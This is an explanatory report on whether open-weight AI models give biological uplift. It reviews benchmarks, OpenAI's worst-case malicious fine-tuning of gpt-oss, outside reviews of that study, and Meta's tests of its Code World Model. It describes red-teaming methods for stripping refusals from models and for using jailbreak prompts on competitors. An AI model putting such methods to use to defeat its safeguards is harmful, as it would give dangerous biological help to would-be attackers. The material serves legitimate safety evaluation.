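# Do open-weight AI models give biological uplift? The evidence, the reported gaps and the limits of developers' own tests

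## What biological uplift means and why open weights change the question

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the billions of numbers that the model learns in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and change such a model. Examples include Meta's Llama, Moonshot's Kimi, OpenAI's gpt-oss and DeepSeek's models. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays under its developer's control, and users reach it only through the developer's service.

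Open-weight and closed language models can both find papers, plan experiments and suggest why an experiment failed. This helps biologists, and it could also help someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Most people in the debate see some benefit in open weights. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, calls them a central part of the AI ecosystem because they support open research and let people run their own models without relying on a third party. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that more than 70 companies signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit them. The dispute is mostly about how much harm a release adds, which depends on what the release is compared with.

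### Uplift as a difference

Biological uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful biological task that comes from having the model:

**uplift = P(success with the model and ordinary tools) − P(success with ordinary tools alone)**

A person's chance of success, whether they use an AI model or only ordinary tools such as search engines, textbooks and journals, depends on who they are, which task counts as success and how long they have. A figure for uplift that leaves these out means very little.

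Even if every fact is online, uplift is zero only if the person would have found the facts and put them together unaided. The second term is therefore a reply to the old sceptical argument that a chatbot can't tell anyone what a search engine couldn't. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, described the alternative to using a chatbot in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* as "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself".

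The second term also causes most of the trouble, because "ordinary tools" now arguably include other AI models. In an invented example, a hundred people with some undergraduate biology attempt the same laboratory task, and 18 succeed with the help of a newly published open-weight model. How much uplift is that?

| Baseline | Successes per 100 with the baseline | Uplift from the new open model |
|---|---|---|
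| No AI, ordinary tools only | 10 | +8 points |
| Best open model already available | 16 | +2 points |
| Best closed model | 20 | −2 points |

All three answers are correct. Someone worried about the release could say that the model nearly doubles the success rate, and its developer could reply that people already have something better.

The last row assumes that the closed model answers. A person with harmful intent may be blocked by refusals and filters, or lose their account, and so do no better than 12 in 100. Against that baseline, the new open model adds six points. A closed model's full capability is a fair baseline only to the extent that a malicious user can use it. When Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), they used a non-refusing version of the closed model o3 as an upper bound on what an adversary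 might extract by trickery.

Some developers report uplift as a ratio instead of a difference, which causes its own confusion. In one trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic expressed uplift as a multiple of an internet-only score of 25%. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, noted that a threshold of five times that score would be 125%. This makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic had not given the range of possible scores.

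### The stages between information and an attack

Guerra describes getting information out of a model as one small step on a long pathway. The person would still have to obtain materials, then design, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Test-writers divide this pathway differently. One OpenAI question set covers ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Experts wrote questions on acquisition, production and later processing for Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a report on an open-weight coding model.

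However one divides the process, a person has to complete every stage to succeed. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that there are five stages and a person has an even chance at each. Their chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, about 3%. A model that makes one stage certain raises this to about 6%, while a model that lifts every stage from 50% to 60% raises it to nearly 8%, so modest help at every stage can raise the overall chance more than perfect help at one. If one stage is close to impossible for this person, help with the other four barely changes the overall chance. This calculation treats the stages as independent, but they aren't quite, since someone who manages the second stage is probably more capable than average at the third, and people can try again after failing. Even so, it shows why a good score on laboratory questions shouldn't be read as a probability of attack.

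A chemical attack by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo went wrong at a late stage. The cult made the nerve agent sarin and killed 14 people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but Transformer estimates that the release it had first planned could have killed hundreds, potentially thousands. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, attributes the lower death toll to the group's failure to work out where and how to release the agent. Most AI evaluations focus on laboratory work, and Götting thinks researchers understand the operational side less well.

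Ho and Berg describe two physical bottlenecks that sceptics of AI-driven biorisk emphasise. One is somatic tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill a person acquires only by doing the work. The other is infrastructure, since virologists point out that a suitable laboratory is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Written questions barely test either. Ho and Berg don't think these bottlenecks settle the matter. On their reading, expert virologists do not rank hands-on skill far above the other obstacles, and quite a lot of people already have access to laboratories. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that how much uplift a model gives depends heavily on who is asking it for help.

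### Novices and trained actors

A novice lacks nearly everything needed along the pathway, so a model could help in many ways but would still leave large gaps it cannot fill. A trained virologist starts from a much higher baseline. The model may add nothing on a routine task, but on a hard one it might supply a needed idea or knowledge from a specialism the virologist lacks.

Developers' risk thresholds reflect this split. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's policy for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. A model reaches its High threshold for biology if it provides "meaningful counterfactual uplift to novice actors that allows them to create known biological threats", as Wallace and colleagues described it in August 2025. "Counterfactual" refers to the subtraction in the formula above, and "known" excludes the invention of new agents. Meta defines two outcomes: CB1,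 in which people of low or moderate skill gain medium-impact biological or chemical weapons, and CB2, in which highly skilled people gain high-impact biological weapons.

The same answer can help an experienced person more than a novice. When SecureBio tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its experts found that the model tended to discuss concepts and withhold practical detail. They judged that this probably limits uplift for novices. An experienced person, who can fill in the detail, might still benefit from being told where the research bottlenecks are.

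Biological attacks are evidently limited by a shortage of motive as well as skill. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, Transformer reports, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history remains the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. The worry about novices is that the few people who do want to cause mass harm have rarely had the expertise, and a good enough model could give it to the small number needed for an attack. Guerra thinks model safeguards might stop a lone actor but won't slow down a sophisticated state programme.

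### What a developer gives up at release

After launch, the developer of a closed model can still filter requests and answers, watch for suspicious patterns, ban accounts, and patch a weakness for every user at once. In 2026, for example, Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. CBS News reports that the company banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

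None of this applies to a copy of an open-weight model on someone's own machine. The developer does not see the requests, so it cannot filter them, and it has no account to ban. It can publish a safer version, but people who saved the old files still have them. The user can also retrain the model to stop it refusing requests or to make it better at biology. As The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* mentions, an open model hosted by a cloud company is a partial exception because the host may keep logs, though that gives a person with something to hide a reason to avoid hosted models.

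Closed models are not tamper-proof, as Guerra herself says, and users do use prompts to get around their safeguards. The bigger difference is that a closed developer that discovers a mistake in its risk assessment can act on it the same day, whereas an open-weight developer has to be right before publication, including about the tools and training methods that other people will later apply to the model.

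Developers of earlier open models often estimated possible harm by counting how many unsafe requests the model refused. Wallace and colleagues point out that this measures the model as released, which a determined attacker will modify. A useful test of an open-weight model therefore measures what it can do after someone has removed its refusals and worked hard to get the best performance out of it.

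### Marginal and absolute risk

Uplift concerns a person and a task. *Marginal risk* applies the same subtraction to a whole release. It is the risk that the release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. *Absolute risk* is the total risk from a model's capabilities, whatever else is available. In the invented example, an assessor of marginal risk considers the two extra successes over the best earlier open model, while an assessor of absolute risk considers whether all 18 successes are tolerable.

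Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out the marginal framing in early 2024 in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An assessor using their procedure first names the threat and describes the risk and defences that exist without open models. The assessor then shows what open models add, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the assumptions behind the result. They found that the research of the time was too thin to establish the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse, including biological weapons. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took a similar approach in its report on widely available model weights. It advised against restricting them on the evidence it had, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. Both documents concern models far weaker than today's, so their conclusions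 about the evidence are out of date, but developers still frame the question in terms of marginal risk.

A good argument for doing so is that if an ability is already free to download, withholding one more model that has it protects nobody and deprives researchers of a tool. But small increases can add up when developers apply the test repeatedly. In the invented example, ten successive releases that each add two points would take the success rate from 16 to 36 in 100, though no developer would have reported a marginal increase above two. Wallace and colleagues warn about this kind of creep and recommend weighing absolute risk as well.

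The baseline has moved. In August 2025, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. By May 2026, gpt-oss was one of the three models Meta used to represent what the open ecosystem could already do.

### The measuring instruments

Evaluators cannot ethically measure the chance of a completed attack, so they use proxy benchmarks, which are sets of harmless or dual-use questions whose scores stand in for dangerous capability. The same few benchmarks appear in almost every published assessment.

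| Test | What a question asks for | Human baseline | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | All the correct answers about a practical problem in a virology laboratory | 22.1%, the average for virologists in their own sub-area, with internet access | Ho and Berg |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | The same, for work with pathogens that experts consider a high concern for misuse | 31% | Meta |
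| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) | The same, for general laboratory methods | 33%, the median for experts on questions in their field | Meta |
| World-Class Biology (WCB) | A written answer that draws on knowledge only a handful of specialists have | Experts' rank against models, without a percentage | SecureBio |
| ProtocolQA, OpenAI's short-answer version | The faulty step in a laboratory protocol, given a bad result | 54%, the 80th percentile of experts | Wallace and colleagues |

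SecureBio developed the first four, some of them with the Center for AI Safety. The VCT has 322 questions, many with images. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) describes a typical question, which presents a laboratory scenario with the necessary information and asks the test-taker to work out which factors to change and which are irrelevant. The format helps explain the low human scores, because a test-taker must select every correct answer, and a virologist who understands most of the scenario can still fail the question. Evaluators of text-only models use a subset of 101 questions.

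The HPCT and MBCT follow the VCT's design without the images. In the WCB, graders mark free-text answers against a list of what they must and must not contain. The WCB has grown from 70 questions in OpenAI's 2025 paper to 96 in SecureBio's 2026 description. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists these three tests as non-public, which helps keep the questions out of training data but stops outsiders from checking them.

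ProtocolQA comes from LAB-Bench, a general set of biology research tasks. Each question is based on a published protocol with an error introduced, and describes the failed experiment that would follow. The original questions are multiple-choice. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), the harder successor, now describes that format as a concession to easy grading. Ho and Berg make the more basic objection that a real attacker could look up the correct protocol.

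"Above the expert baseline" therefore means different things on different tests. On the VCT it means beating the experts' average score, on the MBCT their median, and on OpenAI's ProtocolQA the score of someone better than four in five experts. The experts also often answered only some of the questions, and one specialist's results on the WCB are based on only two questions.

Refusal tests measure whether a model will answer rather than how capable it is, so they have no comparable human baseline. SecureBio's BioTIER contains 542 prompts, some that a model should refuse and some about ordinary biology that it should answer. A good result requires both, since a model that refused everything would be safe but useless. Refusals also distort capability tests. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the HPCT, so SecureBio reports scores corrected for refusals. In such a case, the corrected score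 is based on the few questions the model answered, which may not be representative. GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then gave a partly correct solution, so a refusal doesn't always mean that the model withheld its answer.

Leading models now score above the human baselines. The GPT-5.5 version that SecureBio tested scored 52.0% on the full VCT, higher than every expert who had taken it. Ho and Berg argue that low scores on such tests are a good sign that a model poses little marginal risk, but that high scores are highly ambiguous because the tests leave out much of what happens in a real laboratory.

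## OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two text-only models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It also published a study by Wallace and colleagues of how much biological and cyber harm an attacker could cause with the larger model. No other developer appears to have described a test of its own open-weight release in as much detail.

The models in the study are old now. The strongest is o3, a closed OpenAI model. The open ones are DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, the last two of which came out while OpenAI was still testing. The post *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills* reports that o3 had the best score of any model, 43.8%, when the VCT first appeared. SecureBio later measured 52.0% for GPT-5.5. The gpt-oss results therefore describe the summer of 2025, and the study now matters more for its method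 and for what OpenAI accepted as grounds for a release.

### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagine an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for training models and the ability to collect biological data. This attacker can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing but cannot train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the training run for the larger model as 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed price of two dollars an hour, that is about $4 million, also a seven-figure sum. The attacker could therefore perhaps pay for the run itself, but would lack the expertise and the years of research that come before it.

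This person is not a novice, but OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns help to novices. Wallace and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound on what a novice working alone could get from the model, because assembling some of their training data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the study's methods. Its *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) mentions a case outside OpenAI's threat model, which OpenAI had not asked METR to consider. A biology start-up with more money than the attacker OpenAI assumed could retrain gpt-oss heavily for legitimate purposes and then publish the new weights. Anyone could download them, including novices who could not have done the retraining themselves.

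### Malicious fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower set of tasks. OpenAI calls this malicious fine-tuning when the aim is to find the most harm that someone could make a released model do. The team started with a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b and trained it using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. They used the same training system that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models.

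The first of their two aims was to produce a helpful-only model, meaning one that does not refuse requests. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly zero. Its scores on GPQA, a general test of graduate-level science, did not drop noticeably, so an attacker can remove the refusals without making the model much less capable. People had already published "uncensored" versions of many earlier open models, so this part of the threat was not speculative.

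The team's other aim was to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology. They trained it to search the web while it reasoned, because OpenAI had previously found that browsing considerably raises scores on biological risk tests. They also trained it on public biology question sets and OpenAI's own expert data. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team built a training set for that skill by having o3 insert errors into published protocols. Wallace and colleagues describe these methods only in general terms, and OpenAI has not released the resulting models.

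OpenAI also tried using more computing power on each multiple-choice question, by having the model answer it many times independently and taking the most common answer. This did not improve the score on the test where OpenAI tried it.

### The baselines and the tests

Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3 with web browsing as a closed baseline. Their open baselines were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, as released by their developers. The team acknowledges that testing these models without malicious fine-tuning or browsing understates what an attacker could get from them. In the tests it ran with SecureBio, OpenAI added Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product. Public statements by Perplexity's chief executive imply that it is DeepSeek R1 with browsing, so it served as a rough estimate of how much browsing would help an open competitor.

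OpenAI's own comparison rests on four tests:

- Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting is a multiple-choice test that OpenAI built with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The questions concern things that people outside a field could learn only by tracking down the authors of papers, or by trying a protocol themselves. It has two human baselines. The answers that experts chose most often were right 80% of the time, while an individual expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%.
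- Gryphon Free Response requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. A language model grades them against a detailed rubric. The expert baseline is roughly 20%.
- ProtocolQA, in OpenAI's short-answer version, has 108 questions about faulty protocols. Nineteen scientists with PhDs took it. Their median score was 42%, and the 80th percentile was 54%.
- TroubleshootingBench was new. Experts wrote down 52 protocols that they had used in their own laboratories and that are not available online, then introduced realistic mistakes. Twelve other PhD scientists answered one question per protocol, and the 80th percentile was 36.4%. With 52 questions, each is worth almost two percentage points.

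A model that can browse the web could look up some of the answers. To prevent this, OpenAI blocked websites that contain them, used a classifier to flag suspicious transcripts and checked the flagged ones by hand.

### Results on OpenAI's tests

Wallace and colleagues present their scores as charts, so the numbers in the table come from an unofficial online summary that transcribes those charts. The numbers mostly agree with the paper's text, but they may contain mistakes. Differences of a point or two mean little anyway, because some of the confidence intervals are several points wide.

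| Test | Expert baseline | gpt-oss before further training | gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning | Best open competitor | Helpful-only o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | 63% or 80% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 74.6% (Kimi K2) | 76.9% |
| Gryphon Free Response | about 20% | 0.0% | 71.5% | 76.8% (Qwen3) | 72.0% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 26.5% | 28.2% | 23.8% (DeepSeek R1) | 39.2% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 23.0% | 25.7% | 18.4% (DeepSeek R1) | 32.2% |

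The Gryphon Free Response results are the best argument for OpenAI's method. Before further training, gpt-oss scored zero because it refused the questions, so a developer who tested only the released model would have judged it safe. After training that removed the refusals and changed nothing else, it scored 62.5%, about three times the expert baseline, which shows that the released model already had the knowledge.

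By contrast, fine-tuning helped only slightly on the two tests of debugging laboratory work, even with purpose-made training data. The model rarely refuses such questions, so there was little hidden ability to uncover. The fine-tuned model gained less than two points on ProtocolQA and less than three on TroubleshootingBench, and it stayed well below the experts on both.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser, and the transcribed scores support this. On Tacit Knowledge, browsing added more than eight points to the helpful-only model, and the extra biology training then added 0.3. The largest gain from that training, on Gryphon Free Response, was under five points. The team also wanted to know how easily other people could reproduce the gains after release. A browser is easy to attach to a model. The biology training,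 which was the expensive part of the attacker's programme and presumably what the seven-figure budget was for, seems to have added the least.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3 on every test except possibly Tacit Knowledge, where the two were effectively tied. Wallace and colleagues write that gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on that test, but OpenAI names o3 as the highest-scoring model in the model card, and the transcribed chart also has o3 about a point ahead. The model card gives results for the released version of gpt-oss, while the study used a nearly finished one, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

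The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally stronger than the open competitors, but not on every benchmark. The team considers it comparable to Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge, slightly better than DeepSeek R1 on ProtocolQA, and within the noise of all three competitors on Gryphon Free Response. The exception is TroubleshootingBench, where both the original and the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat every open competitor by a statistically significant margin.

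### Results on SecureBio's tests

The results of SecureBio's four automated tests were somewhat different. OpenAI and SecureBio ran the tests together, using only the text part of the VCT because gpt-oss cannot process images. The scores again come from the unofficial transcription.

| Test | Human baseline | gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning | DeepSeek R1 | Perplexity Deep Research | Helpful-only o3 |
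|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, text only | 22.1% on the full test | 36.4% | 40.7% | 44.8% | no score given |
| HPCT | 31% | 53.6% | 44.1% | 50.6% | 49.0% |
| MBCT | 33% | 48.8% | 43.0% | 44.3% | 47.5% |
| WCB | none | 47.9% | 26.7% | 43.1% | 54.8% |

Wallace and colleagues report that, on average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performs similarly to o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It was slightly ahead of o3 on two of these tests and behind on one, whereas it scored below o3 on nearly all of OpenAI's own tests.

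The size of gpt-oss's lead over DeepSeek depends on which tests are averaged. It beats Perplexity's version of DeepSeek by 3.0 points on the HPCT, 4.5 on the MBCT and 4.8 on the WCB, which matches the team's claim, but trails by more than eight on the VCT. Averaged over all four tests, its lead is about one point. If the transcription is right, the team's figure holds only without the VCT. They may have left that test out because o3 has no score on it and they averaged only the tests that every model had taken.

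The VCT result is also odd because the simplest modification of gpt-oss scored highest. The helpful-only version scored 42.2% without a browser or any biology training, but 38.2% with the browser and 36.4% with the training, which was meant to maximise its biological ability. Chance might account for some of the difference, since the set had 101 questions.

Besides running question sets, SecureBio gave the models longer biological design problems and tasks to carry out as agents, and its staff probed them by hand. OpenAI reports that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1 but remained below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". This is less favourable to gpt-oss than "similar to o3", but the two findings are compatible if o3's advantage appears mainly in longer work. A real project would require reliability over many steps, so the longer tasks are arguably the better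 guide.

SecureBio's comparison does not include Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, which came out after it had finished. OpenAI tested both models itself and concluded that they had become competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Outside testing therefore supports the claim about DeepSeek, but only OpenAI's tests support the claim about the best open models available on release day.

### From the scores to the release

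Wallace and colleagues write that the final decision on release also depends on threat models, safeguards and other evidence, so their study was not meant to settle it. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability in biology even after malicious fine-tuning, which is a judgment about absolute risk. OpenAI also assessed marginal risk and concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It gave marginal risk more weight than in its earlier releases because it would have no useful way to intervene after publication.

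OpenAI's argument about absolute risk relies on a comparison with o3, which it had already judged to be below the High threshold. If gpt-oss at its most dangerous is no more capable than o3, it must also be below the threshold. OpenAI had treated a newer system, ChatGPT Agent, as High in July 2025, so it judged the threshold to lie somewhere between o3 and ChatGPT Agent.

METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold. The model beat the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests that OpenAI had used for it, missing only on ProtocolQA. Even that count depends on the choice of baseline, because o3 passes Tacit Knowledge against the 63% scored by a strong individual expert but fails against the 80% scored by the experts' most common answers. The case that o3 was below High, and therefore that gpt-oss was too, leaned heavily on ProtocolQA, which tests finding mistakes in protocols.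 The fine-tuned gpt-oss did miss that test's baseline by about 26 points.

The argument about marginal risk changed during OpenAI's testing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking after they were released. It says these models had advanced enough that gpt-oss was not a significant step forward. On the transcribed scores, the newer models made the most difference on Tacit Knowledge, where Kimi K2 cut the fine-tuned gpt-oss model's lead from seven points to one. On Gryphon Free Response, DeepSeek R1 was already ahead of gpt-oss. On ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, the newer models did no better than DeepSeek R1, so gpt-oss kept its leads of about four and seven points, respectively.

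OpenAI's judgement that this is not a significant advance seems reasonable for the four tests taken together. But gpt-oss led on the two tests closest to practical laboratory work, where every model was weakest and where improvement would presumably matter most. Wallace and colleagues allow for this, writing that the release may add a small amount of new biological capability and warning that their estimates are noisy.

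They also did not expect the argument to hold for long. They wrote that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach the High threshold. Developers would then need ways to prevent harmful fine-tuning, and society would need better defences against biological threats.

The paper's abstract has changed slightly since August 2025. Wallace and colleagues originally wrote that the results had "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they instead write that the results led them to believe the net new harm is limited. Both versions include the same comparisons with o3 and with other open models.

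In the first version of its *gpt-oss model card*, OpenAI did not explain how it had handled refusals by the open competitors on the long written questions. If those models had refused to answer, their scores would have been too low and gpt-oss would have looked like a bigger advance than it was. In the later version, OpenAI adds that it used jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around refusals.

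### What the outside reviewers examined

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, who has studied AI agents that exploit software vulnerabilities, to review its method. They received an early draft of the study and unpublished details of the training data, and had a one-hour question session with the team. The draft's preliminary results came from a different OpenAI model, o4-mini. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments only after this review, taking the reviewers' comments into account.

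METR's review was deliberately narrow. METR says each recommendation had to concern better elicitation or additional tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible for OpenAI within 14 business days. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the right to review and approve its public account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one passage comparing the discussion of risk thresholds in an earlier draft with that in the published paper. METR says its conclusions did not change.

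By OpenAI's count, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11. The reviewers had marked 12 as urgent, and OpenAI acted on nine of those. METR alone made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. These counts are inconsistent, because even if the other reviewers' five recommendations were all urgent, the urgent total would be 11, not 12. Perhaps OpenAI split or reclassified some recommendations.

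Several of the changes directly affected the evidence. METR had asked for more checks on ProtocolQA, and an earlier version of the test turned out to have overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran every model. OpenAI also added the training data on protocol errors, because METR wanted the malicious fine-tuning to include material closer to ProtocolQA. Without that change, a reader could have suspected that gpt-oss failed the decisive test only because nobody had trained it for the task. The review also led OpenAI to add TroubleshootingBench, which has no answers online, and to replace an older set of virology questions with the current VCT. OpenAI also began to separate failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of ability, and it stated its assumptions about the attacker's resources.

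OpenAI turned down three of the urgent recommendations and published its reasons:

- A reviewer wanted OpenAI to have the model make several attempts at each task and keep the best, across all the tests. OpenAI replied that it had done some of this elsewhere and expected little from repeating everything.
- A reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria, because it represents real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI answered that the test gave a safety signal that no other test did. The choice had consequences, since by METR's account o3 was already above OpenAI's expert baselines on the other three of the original biology tests. It would still have fallen short on TroubleshootingBench.
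- A reviewer wanted a measurement of closed and open models in combination. A person could use a closed model for everything it will answer and turn to an open model only when the closed one refuses. OpenAI objected that closed models rarely refuse the harmless questions in its tests, so the exercise would reveal little about real malicious tasks.

The objection to the combined test is fair for those questions, but it leaves unmeasured a situation where gpt-oss could add to the risk despite being weaker than o3, because a person whom o3 refuses to help doesn't benefit from its higher scores.

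METR recommended that OpenAI give clear criteria for classifying a model as High, including which expert baselines the model would have to beat, and explain the reasoning behind them. OpenAI lists this recommendation as implemented, but METR considers it only partially addressed and counts five of its six urgent recommendations as implemented. When METR raised the matter again after publication, OpenAI answered that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, meaning thresholds set before it saw the results. It did not share the thresholds, its reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR suggests that a developer could show its thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before running any test that uses them.

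## What other developers report about their own open models

Most developers of open-weight models publish far less about safety testing than OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, read the documentation of ten language model families, taking the most popular 2025 release from each of the ten organisations with the most downloads on the hosting site Hugging Face. They looked for five kinds of safeguard that suit open weights. Two of these bear directly on biological uplift: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, and tampering tests, which measure what a model does after someone has fine-tuned it or otherwise altered its weights.

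| Model family | Developer | Filtering of training data for safety | Tampering tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | A section | No mention |
| Nemotron Nano | Nvidia | A paragraph | No mention |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | A paragraph | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | One to three sentences | No mention |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | One to three sentences | No mention |
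| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | No mention | No mention |
| EXAONE Deep | LG AI Research | No mention | No mention |
| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML | No mention | No mention |

None of the ten mentioned the other three safeguards: training a model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages, and tracing copies once they have spread. Casper and colleagues recorded how much each developer wrote about each safeguard, not whether it worked. They also warn that a developer may have taken steps it did not document. Their subject was safeguards, so a row of "no mention" does not show that the developer never tested the model on biology.

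RAND's review, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, covers more models. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practices, which developed mostly around closed models, miss risks particular to open ones. They propose four "proportional evaluation" approaches (PE1 to PE4) and compare them with what developers did for 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four and most met none. Both reviews found that testing designed for open weights is rare, though they aren't fully independent because Stephen Casper is an author of both.

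Neither review covers what developers published with the newest models. In October 2025, Casper and colleagues chose which models to review, and RAND's review stops in April 2026, four months before Meta released Muse Glimmer. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Xiaomi, Mistral and Meta may have disclosed information about biology with their later 2026 releases.

Some biology results for these models come from other organisations. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Reflection, a newer American developer, tested models from several of these companies as competitors to its own.

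### Meta's Code World Model

Meta built Code World Model (CWM), a fairly small model with 32 billion parameters, to write code and reason about it. Meta tested the model's biological knowledge anyway, because the company's safety framework lists biological weapons among the catastrophic risks to check before a release.

Meta compared CWM with its own Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b, which were meant to represent what anyone could already download. The report is dated May 11, 2026, but its references list web sources accessed on September 18, 2025, and all three comparison models come from that year. The results therefore show how CWM compared with the open models of 2025.

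Besides SecureBio's tests, Meta used public benchmarks. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biological knowledge that could be used to cause harm. In BioLP-Bench, a model has to find the mistake that would make a laboratory protocol fail and ignore changes that make no difference.

Meta also wrote two private tests with the consultancy Frontier Design Group and outside experts. For the BioKnowledge Proxy, the experts listed laboratory work that an attack would require and matched it to "proxy agents", which resemble dangerous agents but have less potential for harm. The questions cover hands-on knowledge and failed experiments involving the proxies. The BioProtocol Proxy has 400 questions based on 60 protocols for 15 low-risk organisms. A model might have to spot a missing step or predict the next one.

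| Test | CWM | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, text only | 23.8% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 40.7% | 22% |
| HPCT | 31.2% | 39.4% | 33.2% | 48.1% | 31% |
| MBCT | 32.7% | 41.8% | 38.5% | 47.4% | 33% |
| WMDP-Bio | 78.1% | 86.4% | 83.2% | 86.3% | none given |
| BioLP-Bench | 17.7% | 15.9% | 12.5% | 25.0% | none given |
| BioKnowledge Proxy, several correct answers | 28.7% | 40.7% | 35.2% | 42.2% | none given |
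| BioProtocol Proxy | 43.6% | 46.0% | 51.0% | 50.3% | none given |

Meta concludes that CWM "consistently performs at or below the level of other open-source models" and is therefore unlikely to add to the risk of either outcome in Meta's framework. The company rates the risk as "moderate".

The comparison with gpt-oss supports this well. gpt-oss scored higher than CWM on every test in the table, and their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap on the three SecureBio tests. Meta's wording is a little too strong for the other two competitors, because CWM scored higher than both on BioLP-Bench, where its interval lies just above Qwen3-Coder's. This hardly affects marginal risk, since someone looking for help with a protocol could download gpt-oss, but Meta's conclusion depends on including gpt-oss in the baseline.

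CWM also roughly matched the human experts on all three SecureBio tests, despite being a coding model. Meta bases its reassurance on the other open models having scored higher. Anyone assessing absolute risk would still want to know whether expert-level scores are acceptable in a model that nobody can withdraw once it is released.

Meta made some effort to get CWM's best performance by allowing long answers and trying six system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a question. CWM generally did best with no system prompt. On the HPCT, however, it scored 34.0% with a one-line instruction to work step by step, compared with 31.2% in the main results. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it is enough to move CWM from just below Qwen3-Coder to just above it.

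The larger gap is that Meta did no malicious fine-tuning, reasoning that a malicious user is probably not an expert in developing language models. This assumption is weak because, as METR said about gpt-oss, novices can download a model that someone else has retrained. Meta's reference list includes a 2024 paper by Dmitrii Volkov subtitled "removing safety finetuning from Llama 3 in minutes". Meta calls fine-tuning a valuable direction and intends to explore it in future evaluations.

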